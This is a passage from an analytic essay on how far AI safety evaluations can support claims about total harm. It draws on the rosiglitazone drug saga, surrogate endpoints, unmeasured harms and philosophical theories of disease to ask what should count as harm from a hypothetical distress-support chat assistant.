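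The phrase "biological capability" can obscure the same kind of gap. A written test measures how a model answers experts' questions, while the laboratory trial measured how beginners did on separate tasks in a fully equipped room. The trial didn't include obtaining the materials, setting up a laboratory or carrying the work through from beginning to end, all of which an attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues say their results can't show whether a participant could complete a whole project independently.

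A chain can also fail when the links do meet. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the number of defects in its drafts, and Z the number left after lawyers have reviewed them. To predict Z from B, one needs

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

where the sum runs over every possible number of defects d. The last term is the first link, from score to defects. The other term is the chance of each final result given both the defects and the score. A study of the second link usually provides only P(Z | D), which leaves the score out. Substituting one for the other is safe if the score provides no further information about the final result once the defects are known. This has the same form as Prentice's condition for a surrogate.

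Reynolds gives a case in which it fails. Weak systems mostly invent citations, which reviewers easily spot, while strong systems mostly omit cases, which reviewers tend to miss. Some made-up numbers show how badly the prediction can then go wrong:

| | Low-scoring system | High-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in 100 drafts | 40 | 10 |
| Defects the reviewers catch | 39 | 6 |
| Defects left | 1 | 4 |
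| Defects left if reviewers caught 90% from each system | 4 | 1 |

The reviewers catch 45 of the 50 defects across both systems, so the catch rate of 90 percent is correct. The higher score also predicts fewer defects in the drafts. But the high-scoring system leaves four times as many defects after review as the other, while anyone combining the two findings would expect it to leave a quarter as many.

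The distress assistant could go wrong in the same way. Even if a better reply score means fewer bad replies in ordinary use, and bad replies hurt people, a better score might not reduce total harm. If users trust the better assistant more, they may act on bad advice they would have ignored from a clumsier one, so each remaining bad reply does more damage. Whether total harm rises or falls depends on the size of that increase, which can't be determined from either link alone.

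A developer can sometimes avoid the chain by measuring its last step directly, which Reynolds calls *replacement*. A law firm can count the defects in its own reviewed memos without settling whether the model is good at legal reasoning. Similarly, the wet-lab trial provides some evidence about beginners in laboratories, regardless of the benchmark results.

The trial could not show whether people with a higher-scoring model did better, however, because participants could switch freely between models. It
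therefore counts as only one data point for trial-level surrogacy, despite running for eight weeks. METR proposes a trial every six months. At one data point each, it would take four years to match even the eight trials behind disease-free survival in breast cancer. But METR also notes that adding another model to a trial is straightforward once the participants are there. If researchers assigned each group a single model, and chose models with very different scores, one summer could show whether the beginners with the best-scoring model finish more of the work.

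## What do good results on some harms say about harms nobody measured?

A better laboratory trial would help evaluators interpret biology scores, but it would not show whether the same model makes lonely people lonelier. The diabetes drug rosiglitazone is a well-documented medical example of this kind of gap.

### A good marker and an unexamined heart

The FDA approved rosiglitazone in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. GlaxoSmithKline sold it as Avandia, and it was once the world's best-selling drug for type 2 diabetes (Stegenga 2016, *Hollow Hunt for Harms*). More than 65 percent of deaths among people with diabetes have cardiovascular causes, yet the early trials were too small to show how the drug affected the heart.

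Nissen and Wolski (2007), in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction*, used 42 trials to examine whether the drug raised the risk of heart attacks, though none of the trials was designed to study them. GlaxoSmithKline had never published 26 of the trials, but it had posted summaries in a registry. Stegenga traces the registry to a lawsuit over a different drug. Nissen and Wolski counted 86 heart attacks among 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone and 72 among 12,283 other patients. They estimated that the odds of a heart attack were 43 percent higher on the drug (odds ratio 1.43, 95 percent interval 1.03 to 1.98).

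Dividing those totals gives a slightly lower heart attack rate on rosiglitazone, 5.5 per 1,000 patients compared with 5.9. This isn't a mistake. Nissen and Wolski compared patients within each trial before combining the results, because the trials differed in length and in the share of patients who got rosiglitazone. One large trial gave rosiglitazone to 1,456 people and other drugs to 2,895, so it would add more heart attacks to the control total even if rosiglitazone were harmless.

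The evidence was fragile, as Nissen and Wolski acknowledged. They had no records of individual patients, and reclassifying a few events could have changed the result. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk*, a review, reports that the increase in heart attacks was no longer significant when other researchers re-analysed the data with different statistical corrections. Even so, FDA advisers voted 20 to 3 in July 2007 that the evidence pointed to an increased risk, according to another review, *Thiazolidinediones*.

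Stegenga cites an FDA estimate that rosiglitazone had caused about 83,000 heart attacks by 2007. Later evidence does not rule out that the true number is zero. The blood-sugar results used to approve the drug are equally consistent with both numbers.

### The argument over RECORD

GlaxoSmithKline was already running RECORD, a large trial of cardiovascular outcomes. Stegenga describes it as the company's attempt to disprove the danger, but *Thiazolidinediones* reports that a European regulator had asked for such a study in 2000. The trial randomly assigned 4,447 patients to either rosiglitazone plus one older drug or two older drugs, and followed them for an average of five and a half years. Its main outcome was hospital admission or death from a cardiovascular cause. The two groups had almost identical rates of this outcome, with a hazard ratio of 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16), according to *Cardiovascular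 safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*.

Stegenga objects that this combined outcome was bound to hide an increase in heart attacks. Suppose that among 1,000 patients on the older drugs, 30 have a heart attack and 120 go to hospital for some other cardiovascular reason. If rosiglitazone raises heart attacks by 43 percent and changes nothing else, there are 43 heart attacks and the combined total rises from 150 to 163. That is an increase of about 9 percent, which is within RECORD's confidence interval because the interval allows an increase of up to 16 percent. Stegenga adds that hospitals in dozens of countries admit patients by different standards, which makes the data noisier. The patients were also unusually healthy, with a heart attack rate about 40 percent below that of similar people with diabetes.

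In the RECORD trial, patients on rosiglitazone had more heart failure, as *Pharmacological Utility of PPAR Modulation for Angiogenesis in Cardiovascular Disease* notes, but their combined rate of cardiovascular illness and death was no higher. Dilution may not be the only reason the combined rate did not show the increase, since these patients also had fewer strokes, possibly by chance. A patient who cares equally about all these events might reasonably look at the total, but a doctor treating someone with a weak heart needs to know about the heart failure.

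The drug's defenders later received strong support. The Duke Clinical Research Institute reviewed the trial's records and judged the suspected events again. It found problems in the trial's design but confirmed its main findings, as AJMC reported in *FDA lifts Avandia restrictions but most find action moot*. The new analysis still found no clear difference between the groups when it counted only heart attacks, strokes, and deaths from cardiovascular or unknown causes. This narrower outcome partly answers the complaint about hospital admissions.

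By then, the FDA had limited the drug to a few thousand patients in special programmes. It lifted the main restrictions in November 2013. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug centre, said "our level of concern is considerably reduced", according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013). The agency dropped the last restrictions two years later.

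Wallach and colleagues (2020), in *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, then obtained what Nissen and Wolski had lacked, the individual records of 21,156 patients from 33 trials. In 26 of the 29 trials that they could compare with earlier summaries, the records contained more heart attacks than the summaries. Most of these analyses lean towards harm from heart attacks, but only the oldest excludes a ratio of 1, which would mean no difference:

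| Analysis | Heart attack | Combined outcome | What the combined outcome includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissen and Wolski | 1.43 (1.03 to 1.98) | None | |
| RECORD, original | 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63) | 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16) | Cardiovascular admissions and deaths |
| RECORD, judged again | 1.13 (0.80 to 1.59) | 0.95 (0.78 to 1.17) | Heart attack, stroke, cardiovascular or unexplained death |
| Wallach and colleagues | 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51) | 1.33 (1.09 to 1.61) | Heart attack, heart failure, any death |

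The combined result in the last row owes much to heart failure, for which the ratio was 1.54 (1.14 to 2.09). (A 2021 correction acknowledged that the counts of deaths in four trials differed from other reports.)

If rosiglitazone does cause heart attacks, the increase is probably well below 43 percent. The FDA (2015) accurately said that the data "did not demonstrate an increased risk of heart attack" compared with the older drugs, but the data did not rule out an increase either, because both RECORD intervals include 1.43. Stegenga's article appeared three years after the restrictions were lifted and does not discuss the second look at RECORD, which makes the case against rosiglitazone less clear-cut than he suggests. His criticism of the combined outcome holds up better, as does the complaint that people took the drug for eight years before anyone published a serious estimate of its effects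 on the heart.

### Trials that looked for one harm and found another

In December 2008 the FDA issued guidance, *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), asking companies to show that new diabetes drugs did not raise cardiovascular risk to an unacceptable extent. The guidance was not legally binding, but companies ran many trials in response. The upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8 before approval, and below 1.3 to conclude that there was no unacceptable increase.

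These limits specify how much of a particular harm the data must rule out, which blood-sugar results could never do. Whether a drug passes can also depend on the choice of outcome. Under the stricter limit, the drug in RECORD passes on both combined outcomes, with upper ends of 1.16 and 1.17, but fails on heart attacks alone.

None of the completed trials found an increased risk of cardiovascular events caused by reduced blood flow, such as heart attacks, according to the FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). Some found a reduced risk. Based on such results, the FDA approved empagliflozin (Jardiance) and liraglutide (Victoza) to reduce cardiovascular deaths in people with type 2 diabetes, as RAPS reported in *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes*.

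The trial of saxagliptin was less reassuring. The drug controlled blood sugar and neither raised nor lowered the rate of events caused by reduced blood flow, such as heart attacks, which were the concern that had prompted these trials. But *Saxagliptin and cardiovascular outcomes in patients with type 2 diabetes mellitus* (2013) reported that 3.5 percent of patients on saxagliptin went to hospital with heart failure, compared with 2.8 percent on placebo, a difference of seven admissions per 1,000 patients.

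The harm the FDA feared in 2008 never turned up, but nobody could have known this without the trials, which also revealed benefits that no blood-sugar test would have shown. In its 2020 draft guidance, the FDA withdrew the demand that every new drug rule out this one harm. It asked instead for broader data, including at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure in late-stage trials and at least 500 patients who had taken the drug for two years. It also asked for minimum numbers of patients with heart disease, patients with kidney disease and patients over 65. The FDA (2020) said in its announcement that its advisers had wanted safety data on more than this one kind of heart trouble.

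### A scale that cannot move

The saxagliptin researchers found the extra heart failure because they counted it separately. A trial can also include the right patients, ask about the right harm and still miss it because of how it records the answers. Stegenga's example is the Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression, which researchers commonly use to test antidepressants. Higher scores mean worse depression, and one question covers suicide:

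| Points | Patient's state |
|---|---|
| 0 | No suicidal thoughts |
| 1 | Feels that life is not worth living |
| 2 | Wishes to be dead, or thinks about dying |
| 3 | Has suicidal ideas or makes a suicidal gesture |
| 4 | Attempts suicide |

Imagine a patient who has passing suicidal thoughts and scores 3. After some weeks on an antidepressant, the thoughts become severe and frequent and the patient starts to self-harm, but does not attempt suicide. The score is still 3. If the drug also helps the patient fidget less and sleep better, the total score may even improve. Early analyses of trials using this scale suggested that antidepressants did not cause suicidal thinking, but researchers later established that they can.

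Stegenga concludes that choosing an instrument that is insensitive to a harm "amounts to not looking for the harm". This is right for patients who already score 3, who are among those doctors should watch most closely. As a general claim it is slightly too strong, because the scale would register a suicide attempt or a change from no suicidal thoughts to some.

The developer of the distress assistant could easily build a similar scale. Suppose the scale records only whether each user has ever expressed suicidal intent. A man who mentions suicide once in March and every night in June counts as one user in both months. The developer could truthfully report that it monitors suicidal intent and that the number has not risen. It would be more accurate to list worsening suicidal thoughts as an unmeasured harm, because nothing the developer records would change if they got worse.

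### The sum over measured and unmeasured harms

Suppose a certificate promises that the distress assistant causes fewer than 1 serious harm in 10,000 conversations. Assign each harm to exactly one kind, so that nobody counts it twice. Then

total harm = measured kinds + unmeasured kinds

or T = M + U. The developer has measured, say, injuries from bad replies and leaks of private information, and these add up to M = 0.3 per 10,000 conversations. The promise is true only if U, which includes dependence, worsening delusions and anything nobody has thought of, stays below 0.7.

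The measurements of M set no such limit. They are compatible with U = 0.1, which makes the promise true, and with U = 5, which makes it badly wrong. Improving the measured results helps very little. If the developer works for a year and reduces M from 0.3 to 0.1, the allowance for everything else grows only from 0.7 to 0.9. Even a perfect M = 0 would leave the developer needing to show that U is below 1. (In practice M is an estimate too. If it could be as high as 0.5, only 0.5 remains for U.)

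Someone might answer that a U of 5 is wildly implausible, and that a sensible person would start with some idea of how dangerous chat assistants are. That may be true, but the idea then comes from somewhere other than the test results. In the notation of probability, if measured and unmeasured harms are independent,

P(U < 0.7 | M = 0.3) = P(U < 0.7)

Unless the measured harms are connected to the unmeasured ones, a person who was 60 percent confident that the unmeasured harms were within the limit should still be 60 percent confident after seeing good results. The developer has to give a reason to believe that such a connection exists.

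The developer could also try to shrink U by measuring an outcome broad enough to include harms that nobody has named. Medical trials do this when they count deaths from any cause. If a drug kills people through an unknown effect on the liver, the count still includes those deaths. For the distress assistant, the developer might compare emergency hospital admissions of any kind between people who were offered the assistant and people who were not. But as with RECORD's combined outcome, a few extra admissions would be hard to see, because most admissions have nothing to do with the assistant. The comparison would also miss the woman who stops seeing her friends, because loneliness seldom leads to an emergency admission.

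### What could limit the unmeasured part

Limiting exposure is the most direct approach. When the FDA confined rosiglitazone to a few thousand patients, it capped the number of heart attacks the drug could cause without having to determine the rate. The assistant's certificate specifies a rate, however, and having fewer users does not lower it. To lower the rate, the developer has to restrict what happens in conversations. If the assistant discusses medicines in only 1 conversation in 20,000, then bad advice about medicines can do serious harm in at most 0.5 conversations per 10,000, however bad the advice is. This assumes that the restriction works and that each such conversation harms at most one person. The second assumption is reasonable for bad medical advice, but not for a computer virus, which one user can obtain in a single conversation and send to thousands of people.

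A developer can sometimes show, without measuring a harm, that a system is unable to cause it. For example, an assistant with no access to bank accounts can't make an unauthorised payment. This argument works for harms that require a tool, permission or information the system lacks, as long as someone has checked every route by which the system might get it. The argument is much weaker for harms that result from what people read, because an assistant that can't make a payment may still persuade a user to make one. The argument also requires the developer to name the harm first.

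This kind of argument could not have ruled out heart damage from rosiglitazone. Nissen and Wolski explain that drugs of its type switch dozens of genes on or off, and that the effects of most of those genes are unknown. A language model that can write about almost anything has a similarly wide range of possible effects.

A *shared cause* could provide the missing connection between M and U. If the developer knew that unmeasured harms were never more than twice as common as measured ones, an M of 0.3 would limit U to 0.6, and the promise would hold. At a ratio of 2.5 it could fail, because U could reach 0.75. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give the example of training text that leads a model to produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions. A developer who removes the worst of that text might reasonably expect both to decrease. Adding a hate-speech filter would also improve the hate-speech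 score, but it gives the developer no reason to expect fewer bomb-making instructions. So the argument holds only if the improvement acts on the shared cause and someone has checked the ratio on systems where both harms were measured.

Reducing one harm can fail to reduce another, even when the same disease causes both. Diabetes damages both small and large blood vessels. Nissen and Wolski write that lowering blood sugar reliably reduces damage to the small vessels, but has had unpredictable effects on the large ones, where heart attacks begin. The connection between the two is real, but too weak for a doctor to infer fewer heart attacks from healthier small vessels.

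Evaluators can also draw on experience with similar systems. This assumes that the systems are alike in whatever produces the harm, which is hard to judge when the cause is unknown. Three drugs closely related to rosiglitazone had different effects. Troglitazone left the market because it damaged livers. Muraglitazar increased cardiovascular events in trials and never reached the market. Pioglitazone, rosiglitazone's closest relative in use at the time, appeared to protect the heart, with 16 percent fewer heart attacks, strokes and deaths on one measure. Before 2007, someone reasoning from these drugs could have predicted that rosiglitazone would damage the liver, harm the heart or protect the heart.

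The known results may also understate the risk of harm. Stegenga points out that companies rarely publish the first human trials of drugs that turn out to be harmful, and that more than 50 drugs of rosiglitazone's broad type have failed in testing, many because they caused harm. Suppose 30 of 60 similar drugs are harmful, but only 10 become widely known, 2 of them harmful. A doctor who sees only those 10 will start from a risk of 20 percent, when the true figure is 50 percent. Evidence of harm goes missing in the same way when an AI developer abandons a version of its assistant because testers got worse and doesn't report it.

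Experience is most useful when people have measured the harm in many comparable cases and published the failures. The diabetes trials after 2008 came fairly close to this for heart attacks, so it was reasonable for the FDA to stop demanding the same evidence from every new drug. Chat assistants have no such record on user dependence. Millions of conversations with earlier versions offer little reassurance if nobody checked what happened to the users.

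When none of these arguments is available, developers turn to *expert judgement*. Relying on it means assuming that the experts know how the harm arises, or have made similar predictions before and learned how they turned out. A cardiologist who has seen thousands of patients meets this condition better than a forecaster predicting a kind of harm that has never happened. Informed forecasters were wrong about how much language models would help novices in the laboratory. The FDA's advisers changed their position on rosiglitazone as the evidence changed, which shows how much their judgement depended on other people's measurements. Experts are probably more useful for naming harms that the developer has overlooked than for quantifying them.

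A developer will usually need several of these arguments at once. It might argue that harm from medical advice is at most 0.2 per 10,000 conversations because exposure is restricted, that worsening delusions are at most 0.2 based on experience with an earlier version, and that dependence is at most 0.1 based on expert judgement. These limits total 0.5, which leaves 0.2 of the 0.7 allowance for harms nobody has named. But if each limit independently has a 95 percent chance of being correct, the chance that all three are correct is only about 86 percent. The three arguments also don't show that the unnamed harms fit within the remaining 0.2.

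### Does this standard condemn every product?

One objection to requiring a limit on all unmeasured harms is that nothing would then count as safe, so the standard would be useless. No manufacturer has measured every harm its product might cause. Nobody has tested whether kettles cause depression, for example, and it would be absurd to stop selling them until someone does.

Kettles do well by this standard, though, because it doesn't require every harm to be measured. A kettle heats water by a simple process that engineers understand, so they can list the ways it might hurt someone, such as scalds and electric shocks. Many people have also used kettles for a long time. Together, knowledge of what the product can do and experience with similar products put a fairly tight limit on the harms nobody measured. The distress assistant is harder to defend because it is new, adapts to each user and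 affects people through conversation, which can influence almost any part of a person's life.

New drugs are a harder case because many reach patients without a convincing limit on unknown harms. But the standard applies to a claim about total harm, and a regulator can approve a product without making that claim. A patient with a deadly cancer may sensibly take a drug whose long-term effects nobody knows. In its 2020 draft, the FDA asks companies to study a diabetes drug in enough patients, for long enough, to find many of the likely harms. It does not ask them to rule out every harm, and it accepts that some problems may appear only in longer studies.

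The objection has some force against people who treat a lack of measurement as evidence of danger. Unmeasured effects can be good, as the trials of empagliflozin showed. A regulator who had refused every diabetes drug with unknown effects on the heart would have kept empagliflozin from patients. The developer of the distress assistant might likewise have good grounds for releasing it, because it helps people who have nobody else to talk to at night. But the developer would have no grounds for promising fewer than 1 serious harm in 10,000 conversations.

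## Which outcomes count as harms, and who decides?

A developer who promises fewer than 1 serious harm in 10,000 conversations has to decide what counts as a serious harm. Suppose the woman who talked to the distress assistant every night for five months and stopped seeing her friends says she is happier than before. Her sister thinks the assistant has ruined her life, her doctor finds nothing wrong with her, and no law forbids what happened. These people may agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether to count her case as a serious harm.

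Philosophers of medicine have argued for half a century about what makes a condition a disease, which is a similar question. Some think biology determines this, and others think people's values do. Hardly anyone has applied this debate to AI. *Justificatory explanations in machine learning* comes closest, describing one theory of health as part of a discussion of how key concepts drive engineering decisions. Any comparison with safety testing is therefore an extrapolation, and parts of it do not hold.

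### Disease as a biological fact

Doctors traditionally hold that health is the absence of disease, which is informative only if we can explain disease without mentioning health. Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, explains disease in a way he thinks requires no value judgements, a position known as *naturalism*. Each part of the body has functions, which are its typical contributions to survival and reproduction. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping keeps the animal alive. A disease is an internal state that makes some function less efficient than is typical for people of the same sex and age group, whom Boorse calls the *reference class*.

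Write e for how efficiently a person's organ does its job, m(R) for the average in reference class R, and d for the shortfall that still counts as normal. The person then has a disease if

e < m(R) − d

Boorse admits that d is a convention. He thinks this seldom matters, because most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard. But *Current Dilemmas in Defining the Boundaries of Disease* (2017) uses polycystic ovary syndrome, chronic kidney disease and heart attacks to argue that the theory gives doctors too little guidance on where to draw the line.

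The theory explains some distinctions that people's dislike of a condition can't explain on its own. Being short may damage someone's life more than a mild allergy, but only the allergy is a disease. Cowpox is a disease even when it protects someone from smallpox. Being unable to make insulin is a disease, but being unable to make vitamin C isn't, because no human can make it.

Boorse also rejects the idea that people are healthy if they suit their circumstances. An earlier writer had suggested that a small, stocky coal miner, stunted by childhood hunger and hard work, might be better adapted to life underground than a robust police recruit. Boorse replies that this would make a poor principle of labour law. The isolated woman may likewise be well adapted to spending her evenings with an assistant, but something may still have gone wrong.

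For a naturalist, "safe" would describe a fact about the system that an engineer could discover the way a cardiologist discovers a leaking valve. Boorse's theory of health requires each organ to be ready to do its job even if it never has to, so a haemophiliac whom everyone protects from injury still has haemophilia. (*Can hemophilia be cured?* explains that whether treatment can cure haemophilia depends partly on one's theory of health.) By the same reasoning, a model that would describe how to make a nerve agent if its filter failed has a defect even while the filter works. A critic could therefore be right that the model is dangerous even if its developer is right that the filtered product is safe.

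The comparison fails because "typical" is a poor standard for chat assistants. Biologists can say what a normal human body does because bodies have barely changed over the history of medicine, but chat assistants change every few months. The typical assistant may also be bad for people. If every assistant on the market made lonely users dependent, the distress assistant would count as normal.

Boorse faced the same difficulty with tooth decay and with lungs irritated by polluted air, which can affect almost everybody. He proposed an extra clause that counts any limit on function caused by the environment as a disease, however common it is. Evaluators could adopt a similar clause and count all damage to users as harm, even if rival products cause the same damage. But then the comparison with typical systems would no longer help decide what counts as harm, and someone would still have to define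 damage.

### Who belongs in the comparison group

Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, argues that values enter Boorse's theory through the choice of reference class. A heavy drinker's liver may look normal beside the livers of other heavy drinkers, so Boorse has to rule out heavy drinkers as a reference class while allowing women or 70-year-olds. Ruling them out on the grounds that their livers are diseased would be circular, since disease is what he is trying to define. He says instead that a proper reference class is a natural group with a uniform design. Kingma replies that people with Down's syndrome, like men, occur in nature, resemble one another and owe the resemblance to their genes.

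Kingma's main example is homosexuality, which the American Psychiatric Association removed from its list of mental disorders in 1973. Boorse's theory still classifies it as a disease because it interferes with reproduction, compared with what is typical for people of the same sex. Boorse accepts this result but denies that it makes homosexuality bad or gives anyone a reason to treat it. If we define reference classes by sexual orientation as well as age and sex, the theory no longer classifies homosexuality as a disease. Kingma argues that no biological fact determines which reference class to use, so the choice may reflect someone's ideas about normal attraction.

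Boorse has answered that he is only describing the classes that doctors use. Werkhoven (2020), in *Health and Reference Classes*, takes Boorse's side but finds this answer weak, because doctors' habits may express their values. He argues instead that anyone who seriously asks whether a condition is a disease must compare people who have it with people who don't, so that condition can't define the comparison group. This rules out heavy drinkers and short-sighted people as comparison groups. Species and sex can still define them, because it makes no sense to ask whether being a parrot or being female is a disease. Werkhoven admits that age is harder, since people sometimes ask whether it is unhealthy to be old.

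The rule is a good one, but it doesn't fully answer Kingma, because somebody still has to judge which questions make sense. Someone may find it as odd to ask whether being gay is a disease as to ask whether being female is, and that person will see no reason to exclude sexual orientation. In *Health as a Secondary Property*, Broadbent accepts Kingma's objection and extends it, asking why doctors shouldn't use postcodes or favourite colours. But he denies that disease is value-laden. He treats health as something like colour, which depends partly on observers but not on what they approve of.

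Doctors do not always use Boorse's classes anyway. Binney (2022), in *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture*, examines how they diagnose weak bones. The usual measure is a T-score:

T = (patient's bone density − average for young women) ÷ standard deviation for young women

A T-score of −2.5 or lower means osteoporosis, even if the patient is a woman of 80 or an elderly man. Suppose young women have an average bone density of 1.00 grams per square centimetre, with a standard deviation of 0.12. A woman of 80 with a density of 0.70 has a T-score of −2.5, so she has osteoporosis. But if women her age average 0.76 with the same standard deviation, she is only half a standard deviation below them, and her bones would be normal by Boorse's method.

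Boorse has suggested that old age may not be a proper stage of human life, in which case young adults would be the right standard for everyone. He concedes that this would make menopause a disease. Binney finds a more practical motive for using this standard in the medical literature. Doctors wanted to predict broken bones and thought that people with the same fracture risk should get the same diagnosis.

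Safety evaluators have to make a similar choice. Suppose the distress assistant gives a dangerous reply in 2 of every 1,000 crisis conversations, compared with 5 for rival assistants and 0.5 for trained counsellors. It is safer than its rivals but four times as likely as a counsellor to give a dangerous reply. Under Werkhoven's rule, an evaluator asking whether chat assistants are good for people in crisis needs to compare their users with people who talked to a counsellor, a friend or nobody, rather than with users of other chat assistants.

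### Dysfunction that does harm

*The concept of disease in the time of COVID-19* describes the philosopher Jerome Wakefield's *harmful dysfunction* account of disease. On this account, a person has a disease only if some internal mechanism fails to do what it evolved to do and the failure harms the person by the standards of their culture. The definition combines a factual question about whether the mechanism has failed with a value judgment about whether the failure is harmful. This lets Wakefield say that homosexuality is not a disorder even if it involves a dysfunction, because it does no harm by present standards. He can also say that intense grief after a death is painful but not a disorder, because no internal mechanism has failed.

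Under Wakefield's account, an AI system would be unsafe when something in it malfunctions and people suffer as a result. Engineers would look for malfunctions and the public would decide what counts as suffering, which is a sensible division of work. But many of the worrying cases involve no malfunction. If a company trains an assistant to keep people talking, and it does, users may become dependent while every part works as intended. Wakefield had no need to ask whether the design itself was the problem, because the functions he considered were shaped by evolution rather than by a company trying to retain customers.

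Boorse (2024), in *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, argues against the requirement that a condition be harmful to count as a disease. Medicine recognises many diseases that cause no harm for years, or ever. For example, about one person in ten has a fungal infection of the foot at any given time, and many of them don't know it. Wakefield answers that a person can have a diseased part without being a diseased person. Boorse finds no such distinction in medical textbooks, where anyone with a diseased lung has a lung disease and is therefore not completely healthy.

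The Swedish philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt objected that on Boorse's theory a single dead cell would make us all ill. Boorse accepts that one dead cell is a trivial bit of pathology and that nobody is perfectly healthy. But he denies that it makes anyone ill, because he reserves the word *illness* for diseases that incapacitate people to some extent. He also doesn't think a diagnosis alone shows that a patient needs treatment.

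Boorse seems to have the stronger argument about medical usage, and his separation of diagnosis from treatment would help readers of system cards. Every large language model gives some bad replies, so none is perfectly safe. One bad reply in 10,000 shows that a defect exists. Whether the developer should delay the release is a separate question that depends on what the reply could lead to.

One of Wakefield's examples shows another limit of the comparison with disease. Typhoid Mary, a cook in New York, carried typhoid bacteria and infected dozens of people while feeling well. Wakefield considers her condition harmless to her and therefore not a disorder, while Boorse points out that medicine does classify it as one. Theories of disease are mainly about what a condition does to the person who has it. An unsafe language model, like the cook, harms other people, so a theory of safety has to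 cover harm to them.

Anyone who uses harm in a definition must also say what harm is. On *comparative* accounts, something harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. On *non-comparative* accounts, it harms them if it puts them in a state that is bad in itself. Suppose the isolated woman would have lost touch with her friends anyway. The assistant then did not harm her on a comparative account, but it may have on a non-comparative one, because it brought about her isolation, even if something else would have done so later. An evaluator who uses a comparative account needs a control group, while one who uses a non-comparative account needs a description of the bad state and evidence that the assistant produced it.

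### Disease as a bad thing to have

*Normativists* think that calling a condition a disease includes a judgement that it is bad. The philosopher Rachel Cooper proposes that a disease is bad to have, that we consider people who have it unlucky, and that medicine could in principle treat it. Nordenfelt starts from health, which he defines as the ability to reach one's vital goals in ordinary circumstances. Vital goals are those a person must reach to be at least minimally happy over the long term.

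A normativist has to explain why calling a broken leg a disorder seems to involve no value judgement. *Normative preconditions for the assessment of mental disorder* cites the philosopher and psychiatrist Bill Fulford's answer that almost everyone thinks a broken leg is bad, so nobody notices the judgement. People disagree more about emotions, desires and beliefs, so the judgement is easier to notice there. This may be why tests for help with weapons seem more objective than tests for emotional reliance. Everyone at an AI developer would agree that mass poisoning is bad for people, but some may well argue that a nightly conversation with the system is good for them.

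Normativism faces a serious difficulty when a society has bad values. In 1851 the American doctor Samuel Cartwright described a disease that supposedly made enslaved people run away. Slaveholders thought running away was bad, but it was not a disease. Normativists can reply that a disease has to be bad for the person who has it, and that escaping was good for the people who escaped. This reply is right, but it means that some value judgements are better than others, so a developer can't settle what counts as harm just by asking which outcomes most people dislike.

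A further problem with Nordenfelt's version is that people adjust their goals. A woman who no longer wants friends may reach every goal she has left. Nordenfelt would answer that her vital goals depend on what her long-term happiness requires, not simply on what she wants, and that she may be wrong about what it requires. On that view, a developer could not show that she was unharmed just by citing her satisfied survey answers, but an evaluator could overrule her, which she might reasonably resent.

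For a normativist, calling the distress assistant safe means that its effects on people are acceptable. Evidence still matters, because whether the user stopped seeing her friends is a question of fact. The standard may also vary from place to place, since cultures and periods differ on how much suffering is excessive, as *What are Mental Disorders?* points out in discussing Wakefield. A company that sells the same assistant in forty countries is probably applying one country's standard to all of them.

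*Wherein is the concept of disease normative?* describes four places where Kingma thinks values can enter the concept of disease: everyday speech, the theoretical definition, the method for identifying dysfunction, and the reasons for choosing that method. The opposing camps therefore disagree less than they seem to, because the same score may involve values in one place and not in another. For example, counting refusals requires no view about what is good, but choosing to count refusals instead of lost friendships does.

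Kingma grants that Boorse's theory is free of values once the reference classes are fixed. Werkhoven argues further that even if people first picked out certain conditions because of their values, those conditions may still share a biological feature independent of values. "Safe" seems to combine values and facts in the way Kingma allows, which fits Alexandrova's idea of a mixed claim. Once people have settled on a standard, including a comparison group, whether a system meets it is a fact that its developer can get wrong, but facts about the system don't determine which standard people should adopt.

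### Whether safety is more than the absence of accidents

The World Health Organization's 1946 constitution describes health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, not merely the absence of disease or infirmity. Critics have long complained that hardly anyone is healthy by this standard.

Boorse objects that people who want to remove disease are all working towards the same state, whereas people who want to improve on normal health have to choose a direction. Nobody can become both the best sprinter and the best weightlifter that their body allows. Medicine can't discover which kind of excellence is healthier, so anyone who recommends one is recommending a way of life. Boorse would let them do so, as long as they say that this is what they are recommending.

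Safety engineers have had a similar dispute. Erik Hollnagel, a researcher on accidents and human error, distinguishes Safety-I, in which a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong, from Safety-II, in which it is safe when as many things as possible go right. He argues that where accidents are rare, engineers learn little from studying accidents alone and should also study how workers keep everyday operations running. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects that his Safety-I is a caricature, because engineers have long designed hazards out of systems instead of waiting for accidents. She still defines safety as freedom from losses.

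Hollnagel's point holds for the distress assistant. An assistant that ends every conversation at the first sign of distress gives few bad replies, but it fails people who need to talk to get through a bad night.

But the narrower idea of safety can account for much of this. If a conversation stops someone from attempting suicide, then refusing to have it leads to harm, and an evaluator who looks beyond the reply can count that harm. Boorse's warning applies to the remaining benefits, such as pleasure or companionship that prevents no injury. One developer may want a warmer assistant, another a more candid one, and a third one that keeps encouraging people to turn to their friends. If all these aims count as safety, a developer can offset one injury with a thousand pleasant evenings and report a safer product. It would be clearer to measure these benefits and report them separately from safety.

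### What testers find, users feel and the law recognises

Medical writers often distinguish between *disease*, which a clinician finds, *illness*, which the patient feels, and *sickness*, which society recognises, for example by granting sick leave. One can be present without the others. A person with early diabetes may feel fine, and someone with chronic pain may have normal scans. Nobody's body changed when American psychiatrists stopped classifying homosexuality as a disorder, but what society recognised as sickness did.

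Counts based on different members of this triad can differ greatly. Boorse compares two figures for emphysema, a lung disease. A national survey asked adults whether a health worker had ever told them they had it, and found 18 cases per 1,000 people. Pathologists who examine lungs after death find at least a little emphysema in perhaps half of all people. Boorse attributes the gap, more than 25-fold, to two uses of the same word, so both figures may be correct.

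Harms from AI systems can be divided in the same way:

| In medicine | With an AI system | Example from the distress assistant |
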